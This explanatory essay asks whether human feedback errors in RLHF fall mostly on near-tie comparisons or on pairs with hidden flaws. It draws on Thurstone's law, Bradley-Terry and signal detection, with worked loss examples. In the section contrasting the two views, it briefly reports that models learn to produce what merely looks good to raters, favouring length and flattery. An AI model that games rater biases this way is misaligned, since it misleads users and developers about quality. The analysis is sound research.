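# Does human feedback fail mostly on near-ties or on the comparisons that matter?

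## What is a human comparison, and when is it wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions, declines dangerous requests and keeps an acceptable tone. The judgement is usually a comparison, in which a person called a rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters include paid contractors, specialists and ordinary users who click on one of two answers. Raters get many of these comparisons wrong, and how much the errors matter depends heavily on which comparisons they affect.

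### From a click to a trained model

The method took its modern form outside language, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. Contractors could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula.

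For language models, Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps, which run roughly like this:

1. The language model writes two or more outputs for a prompt, and a rater picks the better one or ranks them.
2. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these choices, so that it can give any output a score.
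4. The language model goes through further training, in which it writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Step 3 matters most here. The reward model turns the difference between two outputs' scores into a probability that a rater would prefer one to the other, much as a difference in chess ratings predicts who will win a game. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions best fit the recorded choices. The data record only which output the rater chose, not how good either output was, so a mistaken choice has the same form as a correct one.

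The reward model then scores far more outputs than people read. In the 2017 experiments, humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Developers also tend to repeat the cycle. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Judging is also easier than writing, so someone who could not write a decent sonnet can often tell which of two is worse.

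The training data record only part of the rater's opinion, though. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces the rater to lean one way. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert explains that almost everyone then reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A rater who picked the left-hand answer with no real preference leaves the same record as one who found the right-hand answer appalling. The chosen answer need not be good, either. If both answers are wrong, the rater can still pick the less wrong one, and the reward model can learn something from that.

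Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, a 2026 survey of current practice, reports that AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing, has become the default. He estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI one less than a cent. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can skip comparisons entirely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose whole reinforcement learning stage used none. Lambert says leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public.

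### What counts as a mistake

A comparison is an error when it doesn't match the gold label, an answer established by better means than the rater had. Gold labels can come from running the code or from a specialist with the time and reference material to check the answer. Accuracy is the share of raters' choices that match the gold labels.

This definition needs someone to say what "better" means, and Coyne shows that RLHF projects are often vague about it. When raters stand in for the developer, the developer's judgement determines which response is better. OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and used agreement with its researchers on at least 75% of judgements as a soft threshold for choosing raters. When raters supply evidence about facts, the facts determine whether they are right. But when raters speak for the public, there may be nothing for them to get wrong,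 and a developer who "corrects" their view of a joke has only overruled them. Raters can make errors when the developer has a standard that they could miss, and "error" is used in that sense from here on.

Raters can agree completely and still be wrong. Agreement is how often two raters, or one rater on two occasions, choose the same output, and it can be measured without gold labels, which are expensive. Suppose the prompt is "Which is further north, Rome or New York?" One output names New York and mentions its snowy winters, and the other names Rome. Five raters all choose the first output because they picture New York in January and Rome in July. Rome is about a degree further north, so agreement is 100% and accuracy is zero. A sixth rater with the same picture in mind would only make the wrong result look more reliable.

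Real panels are not that bad, but their majority vote can still be wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items with reference answers, on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Three raters judged each item without AI help, and their most common answer was right on 62.5% of the items. Everyday comparisons may have a different error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked tasks on which an AI model scored below 70%, and many of the tasks do not ask for a choice between two outputs.

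Agreement among raters can be lower than their accuracy. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, trained raters scored outputs on several dimensions. They matched a more expert team's labels 91% of the time on average, but all three raters on an item gave the same answer only 81% of the time. Unanimity among three people is a harder test than one person being right. Low agreement may also come from ambiguous instructions. InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as company policy, community standards or personal conviction, so two careful raters can disagree.

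*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't even report agreement figures in their methods sections.

### True gap, perceived gap and noise

To say where errors fall, it helps to separate three quantities that the word "difficult" runs together.

The true gap is how much better a fully informed judge would find one output than the other, by the standard the developer cares about. The perceived gap is how much better one output looks to the rater, given the rater's time and knowledge. The noise scale is how much the rater's impression varies at random, in the same units as the gaps. A rater who might give the same answer seven out of ten at one time and six at another has a noise scale of roughly a point.

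A bathroom scale can have the same two problems. Its display may flicker, which averaging ten readings will fix, or it may always read two kilos light, which averaging won't fix. The flicker corresponds to the noise scale. The constant error corresponds to rater bias, a consistent preference for some feature, such as a confident tone, that moves the perceived gap away from the true one.

The usual mathematical model of a rater covers only part of this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets out a version in which each output has a hidden value to the rater, random noise shifts each value, and the rater picks the output with the higher total. The chance that the rater picks the output they value more depends on the gap between the two values divided by the noise scale, so doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the gap.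 These values are the rater's own, so the model includes the gap the rater perceives but not the true gap.

Raters sometimes misclick or stop reading, and these errors happen however large the gap between the two outputs is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so the assumption implies an error rate of at least 5% even on the easiest pairs. They assumed the 10% rather than measuring it, and it helped their system train.

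Leaving lapses aside, the two gaps give four kinds of pair:

| | Perceived gap small | Perceived gap large |
|---|---|---|
| **True gap small** | Two polite notes declining a party invitation, with slightly different wording | Two answers with the same sound advice on a wine stain, one in a drab paragraph and the other under cheerful headings |
| **True gap large** | Two tidy recipes for bottling green beans at home, one with a pressure canner and the other with a pan of boiling water | Two answers to "How do I reset my router?", one of which explains how to and the other of which describes the history of Wi-Fi |

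The party notes are a near-tie, meaning a pair whose true gap is small compared with the noise in the rater's judgement. Lambert's textbook includes a real example, a screenshot of two ChatGPT answers that the site asked him to compare. The answers have almost the same content, so it mattered little which one he chose.

The green bean recipes, however, differ in safety. Green beans are not acidic enough to keep the spores that cause botulism from growing, and botulism can be fatal. A pressure canner gets hot enough to destroy the spores, but boiling water does not. To a rater who does not know this, the recipes look equally good, and the rater might even prefer the dangerous one because it needs simpler equipment. This is a hidden flaw, a defect that makes the true gap large but leaves the perceived gap small or reversed.

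The table cannot show which pairs are "reversed", because it sorts them by the size of the true and perceived gaps and ignores their direction. In the question about Rome and New York, the true gap is large because one answer is right and the other wrong. The perceived gap is also large, but in the opposite direction, so the rater sees the wrong answer as much better. A rater can feel quite sure about such a pair and still be wrong.

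### Two views of where the errors fall

On what might be called the near-tie view, most errors are harmless because they fall on pairs where either output would have been acceptable. If a rater's impression varies by a point, it will often reverse a gap of half a point but hardly ever a gap of five. Rewarding the slightly worse of two good answers does little harm, and the next rater may well err the other way, so a large enough set of comparisons should still favor the better answers. This view fits a rule of thumb that Lambert reports from early debates about AI feedback, which holds that human data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI data is the reverse.

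A little behavioural evidence also supports this. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of responses, and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two at least twice. The researchers took this as a sign of indecision, which a near-tie should produce. The support is weak, because people may also go back and forth when they hesitate between two answers they don't understand.

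The hidden-flaw view focuses on pairs where the gap a rater perceives is misleading. Shi and colleagues open their paper with a version of this view, in which models produce longer and more complex outputs with every generation, people check them under time pressure, and the resulting errors are "trained into the AI system", which learns to produce what looks good. On this view, the errors to worry about occur where the right choice matters and is hard to see. These errors may not cancel out, because raters tend to miss and like the same things. Lambert's own list of known biases in preference data includes length, flattery and the first few words of an answer, which is in tension with the "low-bias" half of the rule of thumb.

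Shi and colleagues' results give this view some support, because people were less reliable on the items where the model needed correcting. Their panels of three were right on about 37% of the items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong and, their figures imply, about 76% of the items it got right. Some of this gap is to be expected, since hard questions are hard for both people and models. Shi and colleagues also don't report how serious each mistake would have been.

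Human feedback can have both problems at once. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes it as "inconsistent, systematically flawed, or incomplete". The near-tie view is about inconsistency, and the hidden-flaw view is about systematic flaws and incompleteness.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing where most of the errors are with where most of the harm is. Suppose 1,000 comparisons contain 250 errors, 240 about party notes and ten about bottled beans. The near-tie view is right about where most of these errors are, but this reveals very little about the harm, which depends on the true gap in each pair and on whether training averages the mistake away or repeats it. Hidden flaws might be so rare that they do little harm in total, even though each one is serious, or so common in technical work that they also account for a good share of the errors.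 Agreement studies are a poor way to find out, because raters who all miss a flaw agree with one another.

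## Where do psychophysical models say raters will err?

Psychologists have studied mistaken comparisons since the nineteenth century in psychophysics, the field that relates physical quantities such as weight and brightness to perception. Their models predict that people err less often as the perceived gap grows, and that the noise scale determines how quickly the error rate falls. The near-tie view is based on this prediction, but the prediction applies to the true gap in quality only if the better output also looks better.

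### From lifted weights to handwriting

In the classic experiment, a person lifts two similar weights and says which is heavier. Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest increase people could notice was roughly a fixed fraction of the starting weight. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 will need about 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. Weber's law fails for very faint stimuli and often for very strong ones.

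"Only just" being able to tell two weights apart is vague, because a person who lifts them again may give a different answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone made Weber's law exact by fixing a success rate, usually 75%, halfway between guessing and always being right. All pairs of weights that people rank correctly 75% of the time should then have the same ratio of heavier to lighter.

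Weber's student Gustav Fechner wanted to measure the sensation itself. Under his law, sensation is proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tripling of a weight adds the same amount to how heavy it feels. Dzhafarov and Colonius also find a surprisingly modern definition of sensitivity in his work, as the rate at which the probability of answering "greater" grows. A person who is sensitive in this sense goes quickly from guessing to near certainty as the gap between two stimuli widens.

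Neither law applies directly to a chatbot's answers, because their quality has no physical unit like grams. Thurstone had the same difficulty with the excellence of handwriting, and in 1927 he proposed building the scale from the judgements themselves. Two specimens probably lie close together on the scale if judges split 55 to 45 between them, and far apart if judges split 95 to 5.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

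The derivation is in Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis*. For a rater who compares the same two outputs many times, it runs as follows:

1. Each output makes a slightly different impression every time. The impressions of output 1 vary around a typical value S₁ with a standard deviation of σ₁, and those of output 2 vary around S₂ with a standard deviation of σ₂. Thurstone called this variation the discriminal dispersion.
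2. On each occasion, the rater picks the output that makes the better impression at that moment.
3. If the impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so does the difference between them. Its average is S₁ − S₂ and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two outputs' fluctuations.
4. The rater picks output 1 whenever the difference is above zero, so the share of choices that go to output 1 is the part of the curve above zero.

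Working backwards from the share of choices to the gap gives the law:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the observed share converted into standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.674 for 75% and 1 for 84%. In the simplest case, the dispersions are equal, the fluctuations are uncorrelated, and one dispersion is the unit of measurement. The law then becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂, so if a rater chooses one output over another 75% of the time, the two are about 0.95 dispersions apart.

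The correlation r describes how a rater's impressions of the two outputs vary together. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone gives the example of a judge whose generous mood improves his impression of both specimens, which makes r positive. The mood mostly cancels out when the judge compares them, which is one advantage of comparisons over separate scores. A contrast effect, in which one very fine specimen makes the other look worse, makes r negative. If both dispersions are 1 and the gap is 1, the rater picks the better-looking output 76% of the time when r is 0, 84% when it is 0.5 and 72% when it is −0.5. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complex things such as handwriting, and thought it fairly safe to set r to zero there.

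Unequal dispersions probably matter more for AI outputs. Experimenters who use weights match the cylinders in size, colour, texture and even temperature, so that all are equally easy to judge. Handwriting specimens vary more, and a judge may be unsure how to rate one that is beautiful but unusual. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagined three specimens, A, B and C, each with a dispersion one and a half times that of the one before. If B is better than A by 1 unit and C is better than B by 1.5 units, judges would prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, because C's greater dispersion offsets the larger gap.

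He also considered two equally good handwriting specimens, one easy to judge and one hard. Compared with the same poor specimen, the easy one might win 90 or 95% of the time and the hard one only 70 or 80%. If AI outputs behave like handwriting, raters should err most often on outputs that are hard to judge, as well as on pairs that are close in quality.

Thurstone suggested that practice probably narrows the spread of a subject's impressions of a stimulus but leaves the typical impression unchanged. A practised subject tells two lights apart more reliably, though neither light looks brighter than before. If raters are like these subjects, experience will make them more consistent but will not by itself reveal a flaw they have no means of seeing.

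Thurstone wrote that the proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments", since excellence has no physical scale against which to mark a judge right or wrong. S₁ − S₂ is therefore the perceived gap, and he did not claim that the law measured accuracy. He also thought it safe to pool many people's judgements only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features.

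### The version that reward models use

Most reward models rest on a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the two differ only in the shape of the noise. Normal noise on each output's value gives Thurstone's model. Noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, gives Bradley-Terry, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables of the same scale follows a logistic curve. The chance that a rater picks output 1 is then

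P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap ÷ noise scale))

where the gap is output 1's value minus output 2's, and e is about 2.718. With suitable scaling, the probabilities in the two models never differ by more than about one percentage point. That is still a lot where errors are rare. At a gap of 5 noise scales, the logistic curve gives an error rate of 0.7%, and the matching normal curve gives 0.2%. The choice between them therefore matters for predictions about how often raters get obvious pairs wrong.

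Sun and colleagues also spell out what developers assume when they use the model. In their reading, each rater has fixed opinions, and the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. Raters' personal biases vary around zero, so the model can't represent a fondness for confident prose that all raters share. Developers also assume that accuracy rises with the true gap, from 50% towards 100%. Sun and colleagues call this assumption reasonable in light of the psychological literature but don't test it. It rules out pairs on which most raters are wrong, but hidden flaws can produce such pairs.

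Under these assumptions, errors fall mostly on near-ties, consistent with the near-tie view. Sun and colleagues consider pairs in which both answers come from the same language model. In one setting, raters label about 67.5% of the pairs correctly, rising to 84% if the answers vary about three times as much in quality relative to the noise. A rater's overall error rate thus depends on the developer's choice of pairs as well as the rater's skill. The 67.5% figure corresponds to quality gaps with a standard deviation of one noise scale. From this, we can calculate that about 82% of the errors fall on pairs less than one noise scale apart, which make up 68% of all pairs. Only about 1% of the errors fall on pairs more than two noise scales apart.

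### Noise, lapses and bias

Real raters may depart from this picture in several ways, each of which changes the curve differently. The first column of the table shows a rater who follows the logistic formula with a noise scale of 1 and whose perceived gap equals the true gap. Each other column changes one thing about this rater.

| True gap | Noise scale 1 | Noise scale 2 | 10% random answers | Bias of 2 towards the worse output |
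|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 29% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |

Neither output is better at a gap of 0, so the top row gives the limit as the gap shrinks. In that limit, an unbiased rater picks each output half the time, while the biased rater picks the one with the favoured feature 88% of the time.

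Doubling the noise scale stretches the curve sideways. The error rate at a gap of 2 becomes what it was at a gap of 1, but the error rate still falls towards zero as the gap grows.

*Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains that random answering compresses the curve vertically. Here, the error rate therefore levels off at 5%.

Bias shifts the whole curve. The rater in the last column picks the better output only half the time when it is ahead by 2, and usually picks the worse one when the gap is smaller. Bias can therefore push the error rate above 50%, which extra noise and random answers cannot do. The size-weight illusion is an example of bias in weight-lifting. People who lift a large object and a small one of the same weight tend to underestimate the weight of the large one, so it has to be heavier before the two feel equal.

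To tell which of these problems a group of raters has, a developer needs pairs with gold labels and known gaps of many sizes. Studies of perception commonly estimate bias, noise and lapses by fitting a single curve to the responses. In *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism*, for example, the curve's midpoint measures bias, its spread measures noise, and a separate term measures lapses.

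Lapses show clearly only at extreme gaps. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only the errors that remain once the curve has levelled off, because errors on the easiest items in an experiment may just mean that the items weren't easy enough. In the table, the noisy rater makes more mistakes at a gap of 5 than the rater who sometimes answers at random, so a developer who tested no larger gaps could easily mistake noise for lapses. At a gap of 10, the noisy rater errs 0.7% of the time, while the rater who sometimes answers at random still errs 5% of the time.

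To detect bias, the developer also has to know which output has the favoured feature. The table assumes that the worse output always has it. If the better output has it half the time, the biased rater's errors average 39% at a gap of 1 and 26% at a gap of 2, almost exactly what doubling the noise produces. Someone who plotted errors against the gap without recording, say, which answer sounded more confident would probably attribute the errors to noise. Moving the confident tone from the worse answer to the better one would distinguish bias from noise. At a gap of 1, the biased rater's error rate would drop from 73% to 5%, while the noisy rater's would stay at 38%.

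Agreement rates can't distinguish raters who share a bias from unbiased raters here. At a gap of 1, two unbiased raters with a noise scale of 1 choose the same output 61% of the time. So do two raters with the same noise scale who share a bias of 2 towards the worse output, although each is right only 27% of the time.

### How AI researchers have modelled faulty raters

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built 10% random answers into their model because people still make errors even when the reward gap is extreme. This assumption limits the damage from a misclick. Under the plain logistic formula, a wrong answer at a gap of 10 has a probability of about one in 22,000, so one such answer strongly pushes the reward model to shrink the gap. With 10% random answers, the same mistake has a probability of about one in 20, so the model can fit it without shrinking the gap.

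A lapse rate of 10% is high by the standards of laboratory psychology. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes a rate of 2%, which caps accuracy at 99%. Contractors who judge hundreds or thousands of short clips, spending a few seconds on each, may well lapse more often than laboratory volunteers.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested several kinds of fault by replacing people with programs. Their simulated teachers compared clips of robots walking, pressing a button or sweeping an object into place, and based their answers on the task's true reward:

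- The perfect teacher always chose the clip with the higher reward.
- The noisy teacher followed the logistic formula.
- The mistaken teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the gap.
- The skipping teacher declined to answer if neither clip was good enough.
- The tying teacher called clips equal if their rewards were close.
- The short-sighted teacher gave more weight to the end of each clip.

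The mistaken teacher's error rate never falls below 10%, twice the minimum in the 2017 model. The short-sighted teacher is biased but not noisy, so it repeats the same mistakes. Because it discounts each earlier step by a further 10%, an event ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the end.

The two training methods Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, and often badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, answers from the skipping and tying teachers were more useful than perfect answers, which suggests that making raters pick a winner in every pair isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher one fault at a time. Only the short-sighted teacher resembles a rater who misses a hidden flaw, since it can underrate a serious failure early in a clip. The experiments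 are therefore better evidence about noise and lapses than about flaws raters can't see.

A rater can also look faulty because the researcher has measured the gap wrongly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that most earlier work assumed people judge a clip by the total reward within it. In their example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, while the second shows a fast-moving car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it leaves out the crash, yet a sensible viewer would probably prefer the second.

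Knox and colleagues propose instead measuring how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. This measure predicted real people's choices better than total reward did. A researcher who relied on total reward would count the sensible choice in the car example as an error and might attribute it to a lapse or a bias.

### Spotting a flaw

The models so far describe how a rater weighs two overall impressions. Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how a rater decides whether a single answer contains a mistake. The theory treats how well a person can tell flawed answers from sound ones and how much suspicion the person needs before objecting as separate factors.

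Suppose each answer causes the rater some level of suspicion, and the rater objects when that level passes a threshold. Suspicion averages 0 for sound answers and a higher number for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two averages is the rater's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the flaw does not affect the rater's suspicion, so the rater objects to flawed and sound answers equally often.

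With a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the rater objects to 69% of flawed answers and 31% of sound ones. A more reluctant rater with the same d′ and a threshold of 1.5 objects to 31% of flawed answers and 7% of sound ones. Accepting an answer counts as the positive verdict, so the false positive rate is the share of flawed answers that a rater accepts. It is 31% for the first rater and 69% for the second, even though both are equally good at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

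A developer who looked only at missed flaws could therefore mistake raters' reluctance to object for an inability to spot flaws. Telling raters to object more readily catches more flaws but also causes more false alarms, whereas better tools or more knowledge can raise d′ and reduce both misses and false alarms. Raters' threshold for objecting may also move when flaws are rare.

If two answers are otherwise alike, the rater only has to decide which seems more suspect, so the threshold doesn't matter. A rater with a d′ of 1 then picks the sound answer 76% of the time, as in Thurstone's simplest case. Accuracy falls when the flawed answer is also the more attractive one. If the flawed answer gains 1 unit from clearer writing, and the rater simply adds the two considerations, accuracy drops to 50%. If it gains 2 units, accuracy drops to 24%. The rater may well have noticed something odd about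 the flawed answer but not found it odd enough to outweigh the writing.

### A small gap or a lot of noise?

Even a perfect record of raters' choices is not enough to determine the gap and the noise scale separately, because choices depend only on the gap divided by the noise scale. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives an error rate of 27%, and so does a gap of 5 with a noise scale of 5. Suppose 73% of raters prefer one party note to another, and 73% prefer the safe bean recipe to the dangerous one. The notes might differ slightly and be easy to judge, while the recipes differ greatly and are hard to judge. A reward model that fits these choices with one fixed noise scale still assigns both pairs a score difference of about 1.

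*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes the problem for a version of Bradley-Terry in which the noise scale varies by prompt. Multiplying a prompt's values and its noise scale by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Asking more raters about the same pair would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but wouldn't show what produced it.

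Comparing more outputs for each prompt helps only partly. Thurstone showed that, if the fluctuations are uncorrelated, estimating both the positions and the dispersions of a set of items requires at least four items and many judgements of every pair. Even then, one dispersion has to serve as the unit, so the method can show that one output is noisier than another for the same prompt, but not how noisy the prompt is overall. Training data rarely meet these requirements, since many datasets contain only one comparison per prompt.

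To resolve the ambiguity, the developer needs information measured in a unit other than the noise. Khorasani and colleagues consider known margins, which are on the same scale as the values. The model subtracts a margin from each gap before dividing by the noise scale. Margins help only if they can't be reproduced by giving each output a fixed bonus. Suppose the rater prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Bonuses of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would reproduce margins of 1, 1 and 2, but no bonuses would reproduce margins of 1, 1 and 1, so only the second set of margins helps. The proof also assumes that the model's exact comparison scores are known, but real raters supply only choices and rough labels such as "slightly better".

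In practice, Khorasani and colleagues set the margins from raters' strength labels and estimate noise by pooling data across prompts. A language model trained with their preferred method beat one trained without these adjustments on 68% of 400 prompts, as judged by a separate reward model. The method also corrects for answer length, so the gain can't be attributed to the noise estimates alone. Khorasani and colleagues caution that these estimates may reflect difficult tasks, unclear instructions or errors in their auxiliary models as well as rater noise.

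Strength labels are still worth keeping for this purpose, but they come from the same rater as the choice. A rater who doesn't know about botulism will rate the two bean recipes about equal on any scale, and only a gold label can show that the true gap is large.

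## How much does a mistake on a near-tie cost?

A mistake on a near-tie does little harm by itself, since the rater has only picked a slightly worse party note. The expected loss of a comparison is the true gap multiplied by the probability that the rater errs. For example, a 10% chance of misjudging a gap of 5 gives an expected loss of 0.5. Manski (2019) calls this quantity regret in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* and uses it to study choices between medical treatments.

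### Why the loss peaks at a middling gap

Take an unbiased rater who follows the logistic formula with a noise scale of 1, and call the true gap g. Then

expected loss = g / (1 + e^g)

For small g, the rater errs nearly half the time, so the expected loss is about half the gap and shrinks with it. For large g, the error rate falls much faster than the gap grows, so the loss shrinks as g increases. The loss peaks in between, where its slope is zero, which gives g = 1 + e^(−g), or a gap of about 1.28. At that gap, the rater errs 22% of the time and the expected loss is about 0.28.

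| True gap | Error rate | Expected loss | Expected loss if the error rate never falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.001 | 1.00 |

This is the best argument that random noise in raters' judgements does little harm. The third column never rises above 0.28, however far apart the two outputs are, because raters are often wrong only when choosing the worse output makes little difference.

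The argument doesn't depend on the logistic curve. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing the better of two options from noisy measurements, shows that with normal noise, too, the expected loss rises and then falls as the gap between the options grows. Measured in standard deviations of a single measurement, the loss peaks at about 0.17, when the gap is about 0.75 and the error rate is 23%. Averaging several independent measurements divides the peak by the square root of their number, so four measurements halve it.

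Statisticians have long treated some differences as too small to matter. According to *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020), Bechhofer introduced the indifference-zone parameter in 1954. It sets the smallest difference worth detecting. Options that differ by less count as tied, and a procedure doesn't have to identify the better one.

One reason to adopt such a zone is that detecting a small preference reliably is expensive. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of judgements needed is 2.63 divided by the square of the preference's distance from 50%. At a gap of 0.2, raters prefer the better output about 55% of the time, so the rule gives roughly 1,050 judgements. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per human comparison, a developer would pay at least $1,000 to find out which of two party notes is better.

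These figures are in units of the noise scale, though, so with a noise scale of 5, the loss peaks at 1.4, at a gap of 6.4. A pair can therefore be a near-tie for a confused rater even when its true gap matters to the developer. Mistakes on near-ties are minor only where the noise is small compared with the gaps the developer cares about.

### When errors don't die away

Suppose instead that the rater's error rate follows the logistic curve down to 5% and stays there, as in the last column of the table. Once the gap exceeds about 2.9, the expected loss is 5% of the gap. It passes the earlier peak of 0.28 at a gap of about 5.6 and keeps growing, so the pairs with the largest gaps now have the largest expected loss.

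Manski gives a medical example of what happens when people set error rates without considering the stakes. Patients with a certain cancer live for one year on average with the standard treatment. A new treatment would either cut this to four months or raise it to five years. A conventional trial has a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. The second error is four times as likely as the first, but its expected loss is 24 times as large (four-fifths of a year of life, compared with a thirtieth of a year).

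Bias leads to larger losses even without a floor. Manski also reports a comparison he made with Tetenov of two ways to choose a treatment after a trial with 145 patients per treatment. Choosing the treatment that did better in the trial loses at most about one percentage point of success. A standard significance test, which favours the established treatment unless the evidence against it is strong, loses up to five. The loss is largest when the new treatment is about eight points better, where the test still picks the established one about 60% of the time.

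The same thing happens with a biased rater. With a bias of 2 towards the worse output, the loss formula becomes g / (1 + e^(g−2)). Its peak moves to a gap of 2 and rises from 0.28 to 1.

### One thousand invented comparisons

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 comparisons, of which 900 have a gap of 0.2 and 100 have a gap of 5. Raters have a noise scale of 1 and answer at random 10% of the time. On 30 of the large-gap pairs, a hidden flaw raises the error rate to 60%.

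The logistic formula gives an error rate of 45.0% on a near-tie. Raters follow it 90% of the time and guess the rest, so they get 0.9 × 45.0% + 5% = 45.5% of near-ties wrong. For an ordinary pair with a gap of 5, their error rate is 0.9 × 0.7% + 5% = 5.6%.

| Kind of pair | Number | True gap | Error rate | Expected errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 900 | 0.2 | 45.5% | 410 | 82 |
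| Large gap, visible | 70 | 5 | 5.6% | 4 | 20 |
| Large gap, hidden flaw | 30 | 5 | 60% | 18 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 432 | 192 |

Near-ties account for 410 of the 432 errors (95%) but only 82 of the 192 units of loss (43%). The 30 pairs with hidden flaws account for 4% of the errors and 47% of the loss.

The split of the loss is very sensitive to the number of hidden flaws, and the split of the errors hardly moves:

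| Hidden flaws among the 100 large-gap pairs | Near-ties' share of errors | Near-ties' share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 75% |
| 30 | 95% | 43% |
| 60 | 91% | 30% |

Near-ties and large-gap pairs contribute equally to the loss when there are about 20 hidden flaws, or 2% of pairs. A developer who audited 100 random comparisons would expect to find two. If we assume a near-tie has a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.2, near-ties still account for 95% of the errors in the original example, but their share of the loss drops to 28%.

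We can also measure what the raters add in the example by comparing them with coin flips, which lose half the gap on average. On the 900 near-ties, coin flips would lose 90 units and the raters lose 82, so nine-tenths of the raters' work saves eight units. On the 70 visible large-gap pairs, coin flips would lose 175 units and the raters lose only 20. On the 30 pairs with hidden flaws, coin flips would lose 75 units and the raters lose 90, so the developer would do better to choose at random on those pairs.

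### How near-tie errors can matter anyway

Even with 30 hidden flaws, mistakes on near-ties account for 43% of the loss, which is hard to call harmless. In the version with no hidden flaws, near-ties are the main problem because there are so many of them.

Expected loss also treats each comparison as a choice between two particular outputs, but a reward model generalises from that choice to outputs no rater has seen. If raters pick the wrong party note at random, the reward model has little to generalise from, but if they tend to pick, say, the longer note, the language model can learn to produce longer outputs.

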